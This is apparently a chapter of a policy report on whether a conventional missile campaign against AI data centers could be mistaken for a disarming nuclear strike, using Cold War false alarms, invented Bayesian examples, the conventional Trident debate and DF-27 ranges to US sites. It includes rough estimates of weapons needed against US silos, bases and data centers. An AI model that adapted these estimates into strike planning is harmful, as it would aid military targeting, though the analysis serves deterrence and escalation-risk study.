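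A story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, shows how a rising missile count can affect someone who has no sensor data. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, and he asked for confirmation. The aide called back and said 2,200, which meant an all-out attack. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates dates this to November 1979, but that alarm came shortly before 9 a.m., and the hour and the numbers fit June 1980 better, so he may have merged the two.

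### Five missiles and one rocket

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported an American missile launch and then several more, for a total of five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite command center. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet alarms came with a grade, such as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". The warning that went up the chain of command therefore included the size of the attack.

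Petrov reported the alarm as false in less than five minutes, though the equipment checks had found no malfunction. His superiors had often told him an American attack would be massive, and he later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." His other reasons were that a surprise attack seemed unlikely, the system was new and unreliable, and the satellite's own pictures showed no launch. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* adds that ground radars had found nothing. Investigators later blamed software that had misread sunlight, which Forden says was reflecting off high clouds.

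Petrov had several reasons for his decision, so it can't show how much the number of missiles reported mattered on its own. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, considers a catastrophe extremely unlikely. He argues that Soviet leaders would at most have responded to the alarm by issuing a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to send a launch order. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

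The 1995 case shows why a low missile count may not be reassuring. On January 25, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs how the rocket came to look like an American Trident submarine missile. The first two stages dropped away too low for Russian radar to detect. The spent third stage then rose into view behind the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would, and the fourth stage burned at about the speed and height of a Trident's second stage.

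The single rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American silo fields would take to Moscow. A Trident missile on that path could have set off several nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, blinding the radars before a larger attack arrived. If that attack came from submarines in the Atlantic, it could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it, or with even less warning if the radars were already blinded.

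Russian satellites were watching the American silo fields and showed no launches, which would have been odd if the rocket was the start of a coordinated strike. But the satellites could not rule out a submarine attack, which may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Podvig doubts this, and thinks Norway's advance notice of the launch probably never reached the radar operators.

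### When the missiles are real

These four alarms raised doubt about whether an attack was happening at all. A compute campaign would clearly be an attack, and only its purpose would be in doubt. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) likewise lists misinterpreting warning information as a danger separate from a false alarm.

Neither reason for doubt would help much in a large campaign. Petrov's reason would no longer apply, since hundreds of weapons are enough to start a war with. The check that ended the 1979 and 1980 alarms would confirm the attack, and even a weak warning system might be able to detect one that large. According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Russia's system appeared able to detect a massive attack but was unreliable for smaller events.

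Disagreement between sensors would also be weaker evidence of a false alarm than it was in 1979. At that time, if radars detected nothing, it was likely that nothing was there. But gliders and cruise missiles can escape radars that are working properly, so an officer trained on the old cases could wrongly dismiss a real attack.

A less famous alarm is a closer parallel because it involved real missiles. On the evening of March 14, 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union test-fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands. The warning system calculates a "fan", the area in which a missile might land, and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that officers convened a threat conference and ended it five minutes later, after determining that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the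 Soviet far east.

In this case the predicted impact point resolved the alarm, and it might do the same in a compute campaign. But the officers only had to distinguish Kamchatka from North America, which are separated by an ocean. In a compute campaign, officers would have to distinguish a data center from a command post or an air base that might be a few dozen miles away.

Waiting can also settle such a question, but it uses up the minutes available for a decision. On October 3, 1979, one of three radars on the American West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact passed, and the duty officer dropped the matter. The object turned out to be an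 old rocket body falling out of orbit. Waiting would be harder to justify with hundreds of missiles headed inland than it was with one headed for open water.

Waiting for nuclear explosions, as the Soviet Union did, would protect against a misreading better than any judgment about numbers, because a conventional campaign of any size would produce none. Podvig thinks Russia's basic procedures are probably still the same. But in 2024 Russia added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" to the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. That phrase refers to the size of the attack and doesn't mention nuclear warheads. Podvig notes that it may be meant partly to make attackers uncertain, so it doesn't prove that Russia would launch on such data alone.

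### How much the number should change a leader's mind

Petrov was informally applying Bayes' rule, the odds formula given earlier. The formula starts with the prior, which is the odds before the evidence arrives.

Suppose a leader knows a real attack has begun and is considering whether it is a disarming strike or a limited attack, which would hit a few targets but not the nuclear forces. All the numbers here are invented. The leader initially thinks a limited attack is 50 times as likely, so the prior odds of a disarming strike are 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2 percent. A disarming strike would open with a large salvo, meaning more than a hundred weapons, 90 percent of the time, and a limited attack would do so only 5 percent of the time. A large salvo is therefore 18 times as likely under a disarming strike.

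It helps to imagine 5,100 such attacks. A hundred are disarming strikes, of which 90 open with a large salvo. The other 5,000 are limited attacks, of which 250 do. That makes 340 large salvos, and 90 of them, about 26 percent, belong to disarming strikes. The same calculation in symbols is

P(disarming | large) = (0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 50) = 0.9 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 0.26

The large salvo has raised the probability of a disarming strike from 2 percent to 26 percent, but a limited attack is still more likely because limited attacks were so much more common to begin with. A small salvo lowers the probability to about 0.2 percent, since only 10 of the 4,760 small salvos belong to disarming strikes. Petrov made this inference from a small salvo, and it is a good one given these numbers.

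A large salvo is much weaker evidence of a disarming strike when the alternative is a compute campaign instead of a limited attack. Estimates of the weapons a compute campaign would need ran from about 40 to 800, so this example assumes it would open with a large salvo 60 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a disarming strike. The ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, down from 18. A leader who thought the two equally likely would raise the probability of a disarming strike from 50 percent to only 60 percent after seeing hundreds of weapons, which is too small a change to base a decision on.

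The leader could infer more from a very large or very small attack. Two thousand weapons would far exceed the high estimate for a compute campaign and would strongly suggest a different aim. Five weapons would be too few to destroy a large silo force or to delay a large AI program by much. Attacks between these extremes are harder to interpret, because an attack big enough to slow AI for years could be about as big as one on a modest nuclear arsenal.

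In that range, the answer depends mostly on the prior and on where the weapons seem to be going. In the earlier example, the odds of a disarming strike fell by a factor of 45 when no predicted impact area covered a nuclear base. On the same assumptions, the odds rise by a factor of 9.8 (0.98 ÷ 0.1) if at least one predicted area covers a base.

| Odds of a disarming strike against a compute campaign, before the salvo | Probability of a disarming strike after a large salvo | If the impact areas are also clear of nuclear bases | If one or more also covers a nuclear base |
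|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 3% | Below 0.1% | 23% |
| 1 to 4 | 27% | Below 1% | 79% |
| 1 to 1 | 60% | 3% | 94% |

Unlike the count, which is only weak direct evidence of an attack's purpose, the impact pattern can move a leader from near certainty of one explanation to near certainty of the other. But the pattern becomes less useful as the campaign grows. If each data center has a 2 percent chance of lying close enough to a nuclear base to confuse the prediction, a campaign against 12 sites has a 22 percent chance of including at least one such site. With 40 sites the chance is 55 percent. A predicted impact near a base would then be common in both kinds of attack and would raise the odds of a disarming strike by a factor of only 1.8.

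### Where the prior comes from

In the Cold War false alarms, it helped that officers already thought an attack unlikely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly relaxed in November 1979, so officers were skeptical from the start. In 1983 relations were very bad, yet Petrov still thought an attack out of the blue unlikely. According to Podvig, one of the main reasons such alarms did no harm was the belief that nuclear war would follow a long crisis or a conventional war.

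A strike campaign against AI compute would probably come during a crisis, after threats and perhaps sabotage had failed. Officials could not then dismiss a warning on the grounds that nothing else was wrong. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have turned out worse if tensions had been serious or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them.

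Threats against data centers could still help by leading a leader to consider the true explanation, a compute campaign. If the leader who gave a disarming strike odds of 1 to 50 against a limited attack also thought, before the salvo, that a compute campaign was five times as likely as a disarming strike, the weights after a large salvo would be 0.9 for a disarming strike, 2.5 for a limited attack and 3 for a compute campaign. The probability of a disarming strike would then be 0.9 ÷ 6.4, or 14 percent, about half of what it was when the leader hadn't thought of a compute campaign.

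Whether warning officers would consider that a large salvo might not be nuclear depends on their training. Petrov's superiors had told him what an American attack should look like. An officer briefed only on nuclear attacks might assume that any large salvo was nuclear. Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether checklists and training could prepare controllers for every situation they might meet.

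The threats could also raise the prior probability of a disarming strike. A state about to bomb a nuclear power's homeland has reason to fear retaliation, so it might decide to destroy the victim's nuclear weapons first. The victim's leader could reason this way too. A crisis over AI therefore makes both explanations more believable, and it isn't obvious which increase is larger.

### When a small salvo is alarming

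An attacker might hope to avoid this by keeping each salvo small. The 1995 rocket is the best evidence that this may fail. If a disarming strike can begin with a few weapons aimed at radars or leaders, Petrov's rule becomes much less reliable. If half of all disarming strikes opened with a small salvo, rather than the one in ten assumed in the earlier example, seeing a small salvo would reduce the probability of a disarming strike only from 2 percent to about 1 percent.

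An attack that blinds radars makes sense only if something larger follows, so a defender with working satellites can look for the larger attack. Russia did this in 1995, and seeing no launches from the American silo fields helped end the alert. This check would be less useful in a compute campaign fought in waves, because more strikes would follow the first. An opening salvo of 40 weapons that destroyed some air defense radars on its way to the data centers would look much like the first stage of a bigger attack, and more missiles or aircraft might appear within hours. The defender would have to wait to see what they hit.

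### What successive waves reveal

A campaign spread over weeks gives the defender evidence that no one had in the Cold War cases, because weapons actually land. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after one wave become the prior odds for the next, and each new observation multiplies them again.

In the following example, which is also invented, a leader starts out thinking that a disarming strike and a compute campaign are equally likely. The ratio in each row is the probability of the observation under a disarming strike divided by its probability under a compute campaign, given the earlier observations.

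| What the defender observes | Ratio | Odds of a disarming strike | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A large opening salvo | 1.5 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| The opening salvo hits only data centers | 1/9 | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| A second wave a week later hits only data centers | 1/3 | 1 to 18 | 5% |
| A third wave also destroys an early-warning radar | 4 | 2 to 9 | 18% |

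Most of the drop in the probability of a disarming strike comes from the first impacts. The second wave counts for less because the waves aren't independent. An attacker who had disguised a disarming strike well enough to spare the nuclear forces on the first day might do so again. How much less the second wave should count is debatable, because keeping up the disguise for a week would lose the surprise that a disarming strike needs. Someone who gives that argument more weight would choose a fraction smaller than one-third, and the probability would fall faster.

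The last row shows that the evidence can point in either direction. Destroying an early-warning radar could help either kind of attacker, but it would help one preparing a nuclear strike more. One such hit in the third week more than cancels the reassurance from the second wave.

A leader who launches on warning acts before any of these later observations are available, so attacking in successive waves offers protection only if the target state is willing to absorb the first wave.

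Even for such a state, past waves are better evidence of the attacker's earlier aims than of its current ones. After nine waves against data centers, a defender would expect the tenth to have the same targets, and an attacker that had since decided to strike nuclear forces could exploit that expectation. Brown saw a similar danger in 1980, when he told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real alarm "to be ignored". A careful defender would have to check the predicted impact areas of every new salvo, however many earlier ones had spared its nuclear forces.

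## The dispute over conventional Trident missiles

In 2006 the US Navy proposed putting conventional warheads on some of the Trident ballistic missiles that its submarines carry, which until then had carried only nuclear ones. Congress refused to pay, largely because Russia might mistake a conventional Trident for a nuclear one. Participants in the debate that followed examined in detail how a nuclear power might interpret a non-nuclear missile attack. Most had in mind a few missiles, usually aimed at a third country, whereas a compute campaign could involve hundreds of weapons aimed at the nuclear power itself.

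### The plan

The Trident proposal was part of a wider program called prompt global strike. In 2003 the Pentagon defined the mission as being able to hit any point in the world within about an hour, using non-nuclear weapons and no nearby bases. The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021), a history written for members of Congress, lists five situations that a Pentagon advisory board thought might call for such a weapon:

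- A major military rival has destroyed an American satellite.
- Terrorists have shipped nuclear material to a neutral country.
- A small package of weapons of mass destruction is sitting briefly in a rural area.
- The leaders of a terrorist group have gathered at a known place.
- A hostile state is threatening to use a nuclear weapon against an American ally.

Most of these targets might move or disappear within hours. Data centers don't move, so an attacker would gain much less from striking them within an hour and could often use slower weapons.

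The Navy wanted to convert two of the 24 missiles on each of 12 submarines to carry four conventional warheads each, for a total of 24 converted missiles and 96 warheads. Only four submarines at a time would have been within range of their targets, so about eight converted missiles would have been available. Their 32 warheads are fewer than the 40 weapons in the low estimate for a compute campaign.

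The warheads were also small. One design would have scattered tungsten rods over an area of up to 3,000 square feet, about the size of a large house. A big data center building can cover a hundred times that area, so an attacker would need many warheads per building or have to aim at something small and essential, such as the transformers.

### The objections

The Navy asked for $127 million for 2007. Congress instead provided $20 million for research that any prompt strike weapon could use, and $5 million for an outside study. The next year the Navy and the Air Force together asked for $208 million, most of it for the Trident, and Congress put $100 million into a general fund for prompt strike technology. Lawmakers broadly supported the mission, but they had worried for years that a launch could be mistaken for a nuclear attack, and in 2004 they had barred the Air Force from testing an early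 glider on any long-range ballistic missile.

Critics pointed out that the conventional missiles would come from the same submarines as the nuclear ones and would look the same to satellites at launch and to radars in mid-flight. Many likely targets lay south of Russia and China, and a missile fired from the United States over the North Pole could appear for many minutes to be heading for one of those countries. Submarines could move to avoid that path, but moving might take days, which would defeat the purpose of a prompt weapon.

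Russian officials made this objection too. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also argued that the United States could threaten Russia's nuclear forces with large numbers of accurate conventional missiles, without using nuclear weapons. Some Russians suspected that the United States might later swap the conventional warheads for nuclear ones to get around treaty limits. In the talks on New START, the 2010 arms treaty, Russia sought to ban conventional warheads on strategic ballistic missiles. The United States refused, but agreed to count such missiles and their warheads against the treaty's limits.

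In *Conventional Prompt Global Strike*, a defense of the program from the National Institute for Public Policy, Scheber, Schneider and colleagues (2012) call the Russian and Chinese concerns exaggerated. They think officials hinted at nuclear retaliation to stop the program, and note that Russian military officers contradicted the politicians by calling such a response highly unlikely. The Russians did have a motive to exaggerate, but their fear for their nuclear forces had some basis in American planning. Early supporters of the program hoped that conventional missiles could take over part of the nuclear war plan, and one industry analyst estimated that they could cover 10 to 30 percent of its targets.

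### A handful of missiles

The main reply to the critics was that the United States would fire very few missiles. The National Academies' *U.S. Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2008), a study Congress had paid for, judged the risk of nuclear retaliation very low. Its committee thought it very improbable that a foreign government would mistake "only a handful of missiles" for the start of an American nuclear attack. Even a Russian leader who made that mistake could safely wait, because so few missiles could not significantly weaken Russia's ability to respond. The committee unanimously recommended testing the conventional Trident and deploying it if the tests succeeded.

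This reply rests on two claims. The first, that a small attack is unlikely to be the start of a nuclear war, is Petrov's reasoning, and it no longer applies once a salvo contains hundreds of weapons. The second, that the victim can safely wait and see, depends on how much of its nuclear force it could lose by waiting.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that waiting through a real disarming strike would cost the victim a share *s* of its nuclear force, and that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be *B* times as bad as losing the whole force. Launching on warning then looks better than waiting only if

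odds of a disarming strike > *B* ÷ *s*

Let *B* be 10, an invented figure. The leader would then need odds of 500 to 1 before launching if the salvo could destroy only 2 percent of the force, but only 10 to 1 if it could destroy all of it. In the most alarming case in the earlier table of salvos and impact areas, the probability of a disarming strike was 94 percent, or odds of about 15 to 1. A leader that confident would wait out the small salvo but launch in response to the large one. The calculation leaves out a great deal, but it shows that a bigger salvo can make a hasty launch more likely even if it doesn't change how likely the leader thinks a disarming strike is.

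The value of *s* also depends on the victim. The National Academies committee thought that China, whose nuclear forces were much smaller than Russia's, might be somewhat more likely to see a small attack as a serious threat.

A Trident salvo would also look larger than it was. The arms treaty in force in 2008 counted each Trident missile as eight warheads, while the conventional version would have carried four at most. Forty conventional warheads would need ten missiles, which a cautious defender might treat as 80 nuclear warheads. Eight hundred would need 200 missiles, which the same defender might treat as 1,600 nuclear warheads, far more than the 900 needed to aim two at every American silo. Radars might be able to count the warheads once the missiles had released them, but by then the defender would have lost several minutes.

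The committee did not extend its reply to large attacks. It warned that a country might interpret the launch of many conventional missiles as an attempted disarming first strike, and wrote that larger deployments would raise "profound issues" that nobody had adequately explored. It also struggled to imagine a case in which the benefits of using these weapons against Russia or China would outweigh the risks.

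Some supporters of the program wanted many more missiles than the Trident plan provided. Scheber and colleagues discuss a proposed weapon that would fit the standard launch cells on American warships and attack submarines. There were more than 7,500 of these cells, so filling one in ten would have given the Navy about 750 weapons, close to the high estimate for a compute campaign. A force that size would have undermined the claim that an American attack would always be too small to disarm anyone.

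### Separate bases and different flight paths

Other replies relied on making conventional missiles look different from nuclear ones. Scheber and colleagues list four things a country with good sensors could observe: where the missile was fired, the heat of its first stage, its path in mid-flight, and whether it steered near the target, which American nuclear warheads at the time did not do.

Their main example is a missile that the Air Force hoped to base on the coast at sites such as Vandenberg, California, far from the nuclear silos. Russian satellites could watch the silo fields and confirm that nothing had left them. The rocket used in the program's tests burned much brighter than the first stage of a nuclear missile. The rocket would release a glider at about 500,000 feet, which would descend to around 150,000 feet, far below the path of a nuclear warhead on a long-range missile. They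 concede that a conventional missile flying a ballistic path on an existing nuclear booster would look identical to a nuclear one at launch and in mid-flight, which was the problem with the conventional Trident.

Government Executive's *Science panel backs conventional trident missile* (2008) reports that some critics of the Trident plan thought land-based missiles would reduce ambiguity better. A foreign government can photograph or inspect a base on land, but it can't easily check what a hidden submarine is carrying.

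The National Academies committee doubted that any of this would fully reassure another government. Any long-range missile able to carry a conventional warhead could also carry a nuclear one, and Russia would not trust America to say which kind it carried. Inspections would help, but the Congressional Research Service points out that crews could change the warheads after the inspectors left. New START provided for inspections, but it took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed only one five-year extension, so it could not last beyond February 2026.

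Unlike the argument from small numbers, these replies don't depend on the size of the attack. Two hundred launches from a coastal base, with none from the silo fields, would be at least as distinctive as two. If the attacker had spent years testing the weapon and practicing with it in public, the victim's officers would also be more likely to think first of a conventional attack, as they already do with bombers that once had only a nuclear role.

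Yet separate bases and distinct flight paths mostly help the defender identify the weapon, and in a compute campaign it must also identify the target. Even if the defender were certain that all 200 missiles were conventional, it would still have to determine whether they were heading for data centers or silos, because accurate conventional warheads might destroy some nuclear forces. The Trident debate was mostly about strikes on third countries, where an observing country that knew the warhead was conventional and the target distant would have known it was not under attack.

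Acton considered several escalation risks more serious than warhead ambiguity, and one of them can arise before anyone fires. A state that fears that conventional missiles could destroy its nuclear weapons may feel pressure to use those weapons first, or to threaten to. Making the missiles easier to recognize as conventional would not reduce that fear.

Another proposed remedy was for the United States to notify Russia, either before a planned launch or over a dedicated hotline after firing. Critics answered that a sudden strike on a fleeting target would leave little time for this. An attacker planning to bomb data centers would have plenty of time to give notice, but the victim would still have to decide whether to believe it.

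### Ballistic missiles or gliders

The Pentagon came to prefer gliders, partly because their flight paths would distinguish them from nuclear ballistic missiles and so reduce warhead ambiguity. But the same flight paths increase destination ambiguity, because they make it hard to predict where a glider is headed.

Bunn and Manzo (2011), in *Conventional Prompt Global Strike*, a National Defense University paper, therefore preferred the conventional Trident on this point. They argued that if early-warning systems were working, Russian and Chinese officials could tell more quickly whether a Trident would land on their territory. The National Academies committee made the related point that an observer won't overreact if it detects nothing or can track the missile accurately. The danger comes from partial information, such as when satellites see a glider launch but radars can't show where it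 is going.

Acton lists six features that would help limit escalation and says no candidate weapon had all of them. The table applies his list to the Trident plan and to a glider on a new booster.

| Feature | Conventional Trident | Glider on a new booster | Would it help in a compute campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed apart from nuclear weapons | No | Possible | Yes, in identifying the weapon |
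| Flight path unlike a nuclear missile's | No | Yes | Yes, in identifying the weapon |
| Booster with no nuclear history | No | Yes | Yes, in identifying the weapon |
| Predictable path | Mostly | No | Yes, in identifying the target |
| Path visible to radar in mid-flight | Yes | No | Yes, in identifying the target |
| Small numbers | Yes, 24 missiles | Depends on how many the state buys | Not if the campaign needs hundreds |

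A ballistic missile might have most of these features if it used a new booster and were launched from a ship or submarine that carries no nuclear weapons, but its flight path would still resemble that of a nuclear missile.

To compare gliders with ballistic missiles, suppose that a leader initially considers a disarming strike and a compute campaign equally likely. Seeing a large salvo multiplies the odds of a disarming strike by 1.5, as in the earlier examples. Suppose also that an attacker would choose gliders for four in five compute campaigns and one in five disarming strikes, and ballistic missiles for the rest. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the choice of weapon and the impact pattern as independent.

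| What the defender sees | Odds of a disarming strike | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A large salvo of gliders | 0.375 to 1 | 27% |
| A large salvo of ballistic missiles, destinations still unknown | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The same missiles, with impact areas clear of nuclear bases | 0.13 to 1 | 12% |
| The same missiles, with at least one impact area covering a base | 59 to 1 | 98% |

Ballistic missiles cause much more alarm at launch than gliders, but radar tracks can then largely remove that alarm, while the defender may learn little more about gliders until they land. On these numbers, an attacker whose targets all lie far from nuclear bases would alarm the defender less by using ballistic missiles, provided the defender waited for the tracks. If even one target lay close to a base, gliders would be less alarming.

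The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the victim would treat gliders as evidence of a compute campaign. If it thought gliders equally likely in both kinds of attack, seeing them would leave its estimate of the probability of a disarming strike at 60 percent.

### What replaced the conventional Trident

Congress never funded deployment of the conventional Trident, and the Pentagon moved on to gliders. The Air Force's long-range design failed in both of its flight tests. An Army glider flew 2,400 miles across the Pacific in November 2011, but controllers destroyed a second one four seconds after launch in 2014 because of a booster problem. In 2012 the Pentagon had dropped the word "global" from the program's name, which allowed it to consider shorter-range missiles launched from the sea. A version of the Army glider sized for submarines flew more than 2,000 nautical miles from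 Hawaii in October 2017.

The services then agreed to share one design, the Common Hypersonic Glide Body. The Army planned to launch it from the ground, and the Navy from Zumwalt-class destroyers and Virginia-class attack submarines. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy hoped in 2021 to have it on the destroyers by fiscal year 2025, and requested $1.4 billion for the program for 2022, more than ten times its first request for the Trident plan. The program had missed dates before, including the 2017 flight, which came about a year late, so the 2025 target is weak evidence that any ship carries the weapon in late 2026.

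Unlike its predecessor, the new missile has a new booster, is not launched from the submarines that carry nuclear Tridents, and would follow a path that looks different from a nuclear ballistic missile's. But the defender still could not reliably predict where it was going.

The United States has also moved away from the idea of a small force. Officials originally described prompt strike as a "niche" capability for a few critical targets. By 2018 Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, described hypersonic weapons as tactical assets for regional wars, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that they would no longer be a niche capability in this role. A Russian or Chinese officer who sees several of these missiles launch will have less reason to assume that only a handful are coming.

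## A Chinese campaign against American data centers

China has since fielded a conventional ballistic missile that can reach another continent, the kind of weapon Congress refused to pay for in 2006. The Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, published on December 23, 2025, lists the DF-27 as a fielded conventional intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with an estimated range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. According to *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM and ASBM* (Erickson, 2025), China is the first country publicly assessed to have such a weapon in service. The DF-27 also has an anti-ship version.

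The 2024 edition of the Pentagon's report had said the DF-27 might also carry a nuclear warhead or a glider, so American officers who identified a DF-27 by its rocket plume still would not know what it carried. Erickson warns that using missile families with both nuclear-capable and conventional versions could make misreading more likely in a crisis.

### What the DF-27 can reach

A missile with a range of 8,000 km can reach Alaska, Hawaii and part of the continental United States, but how much depends on where in China it is launched. The table gives approximate great-circle distances from Beijing and from the most favorable launch point, China's northeastern tip on the Russian border.

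| Place | What is there | From the northeastern tip | From Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchorage | Alaskan air and missile defenses | 4,700 km | 6,400 km |
| Honolulu | Pacific Fleet headquarters | 6,600 km | 8,200 km |
| Seattle area | Naval Base Kitsap, a nuclear submarine port | 7,000 km | 8,700 km |
| Quincy, Washington | Data centers | 7,200 km | 8,800 km |
| Great Falls, Montana | Malmstrom Air Force Base and its silos | 7,600 km | 9,200 km |
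| Silicon Valley | Data centers | 7,900 km | 9,600 km |
| Minot, North Dakota | Silos and bombers | 8,000 km | 9,500 km |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | F. E. Warren Air Force Base, data centers | 8,500 km | 10,100 km |
| Phoenix | Data centers | 8,800 km | 10,500 km |
| Columbus, Ohio | Data centers | 9,500 km | 10,900 km |
| Abilene, Texas | A very large AI campus used by OpenAI | 9,500 km | 11,200 km |
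| Northern Virginia | The world's largest cluster of data centers | 9,800 km | 11,100 km |

From China's northeastern tip, the DF-27 could reach data centers in the Pacific Northwest and, barely, Silicon Valley. Texas, Arizona, Ohio and Virginia, which have much of the country's computing, are out of range. From Beijing, the missile could not reach any of the data-center regions in the table. Missiles fired from the tip would also cross Russian territory, so Russia's warning officers would have to work out where they were going too.

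Three of the eight major nuclear bases on the Heritage Foundation's map, Kitsap, Malmstrom and Minot, lie within 8,000 km of the tip, though Minot only just. A large DF-27 salvo toward the northern plains would therefore be alarming, because there are silos in that direction and few large data centers within range. If the Chinese government said the missiles were aimed at data centers in Texas or Virginia, American officers who trusted the published range would have reason to disbelieve that claim.

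The DF-27's real range may be longer. Robert Farley, a political scientist at the University of Kentucky, writes in 19FortyFive's *China's 'Conventional' DF-27 ICBM* that a glider would extend the range, and he lists San Diego among the places at risk. San Diego is about 8,500 km from the tip, so the missile would need that extra range to hit it. A glider launched at data centers in Arizona or Texas would also fly a path that the defender couldn't predict.

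China could instead put conventional warheads on its longer-range nuclear missiles. Hu Xijin, a retired editor with a large online following who writes as a private citizen, proposed this in *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centers, China Should Hit Back at Its Homeland* (2026), a response to the CNAS report. He wants China to answer an attack on its data centers by striking American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and also targets in the United States, using ICBMs refitted with conventional warheads. He estimates that each missile would cost a few hundred million yuan. At 300 million yuan each, the weapons for a compute campaign would cost 12 billion yuan under the low estimate of 40 weapons and 240 billion yuan (roughly $34 billion) under the high estimate of 800.

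Refitted missiles would have the same main problem as the conventional Trident, because their launch and flight would look the same as the nuclear version's. China could also launch them from bases where it keeps nuclear missiles.

Most of China's existing missiles could not take part because their range is too short. The Straits Times' *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away* (2026) puts the arsenal at more than 3,150 ballistic missiles, but Erickson explains that China concentrated its conventional missiles at ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which reach bases in Asia and the western Pacific. China is therefore far from being able to fire a 40-missile salvo at the American interior, and much further from being able to fire 800.

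### Submarines, bombers and smuggled drones

Cruise missiles are another way to strike the American interior. According to *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021), Russia already had conventional cruise missiles that submarines and bombers could fire at the continental United States, and China was developing a long-range bomber and a submarine, the Type 093B, to carry guided missiles.

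Suppose a Chinese submarine 200 km off California carried missiles with the 1,600 km range of the American Tomahawk. The missiles could reach Phoenix or Salt Lake City, but not Abilene or Virginia. To hit Virginia, the submarine would have to sail to the Atlantic. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each submarine carried 20 missiles, two submarines could launch the low estimate of 40 weapons, but the high estimate of 800 would require 40 submarines.

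A subsonic cruise missile takes more than an hour and a half to fly 1,400 km, so the defender might have much longer to act than it would against a ballistic missile. If nothing detected the missile until it hit, the defender would have no time to act. A partial sighting would be the most confusing outcome. If one coastal radar detected six low-flying missiles heading inland, officers could not tell how many others it had missed, whether any were nuclear, or where they would turn.

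Bombers would take even longer. A subsonic aircraft needs about ten hours to fly the 8,700 km from Beijing to Seattle, and radars in Alaska and northern Canada would probably detect an ordinary bomber well before it reached the interior. In July 2024 American and Canadian fighters intercepted two Chinese H-6 bombers flying with two Russian bombers near Alaska. A stealth bomber might avoid detection. Unlike a ballistic missile, either kind of bomber can turn back, which gives the two governments time to talk.

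Agents could also smuggle small drones into the country and release them from trucks a few kilometers from a data center. The government might first learn of the attack from a security guard's call. Nobody would mistake a small drone's explosion for a nuclear one, so the first impact would end any ambiguity about the warheads. But the government would still be uncertain about the remaining targets, because the same drones could attack bombers parked in the open and it would not know how many other trucks were waiting.

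Small drones also carry little explosive, so destroying the chips inside dozens of large buildings would take very many drones or repeated attacks. Drones therefore suit a long campaign better than a single strike.

### How the totals compare with American nuclear targets

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* lists about 400 Minuteman III missiles, in wings at F. E. Warren, Malmstrom and Minot, and 50 spare silos. Each underground launch center normally controls ten silos, so the 450 silos have 45 centers. Nuclear-capable bombers use three main bases, Minot, Barksdale and Whiteman, and the missile submarines use two ports, Kitsap and Kings Bay.

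The table compares a nuclear attack on these targets with a conventional one. The nuclear column assumes two warheads per silo or launch center and one or two per base or port. The conventional column assumes weapons that usually land within 30 meters of their aim point. Its figures for silos and launch centers come from a calculation explained below. Its figures for bombers and submarines are rough guesses of one weapon per parked bomber and two or three per submarine in port.

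| Target | Number | Nuclear warheads | Conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded silos | 400 | 800 | About 25,000 |
| Launch centers | 45 | 90 | About 2,800, if as hard as silos |
| Bomber bases | 3 | 3 to 6 | About 100 |
| Submarine ports | 2 | 2 to 4 | About 15 |

At the low estimate for a compute campaign, an opening salvo of 40 weapons would be far too small to destroy the silos. But if American officers assumed the weapons were nuclear, 40 would be enough to hit every bomber base and submarine port, with about 30 left for command posts. At the high estimate, a salvo of 800 would match the number needed to aim two nuclear warheads at every loaded silo. Either salvo would therefore be consistent with some form of nuclear attack on the United States.

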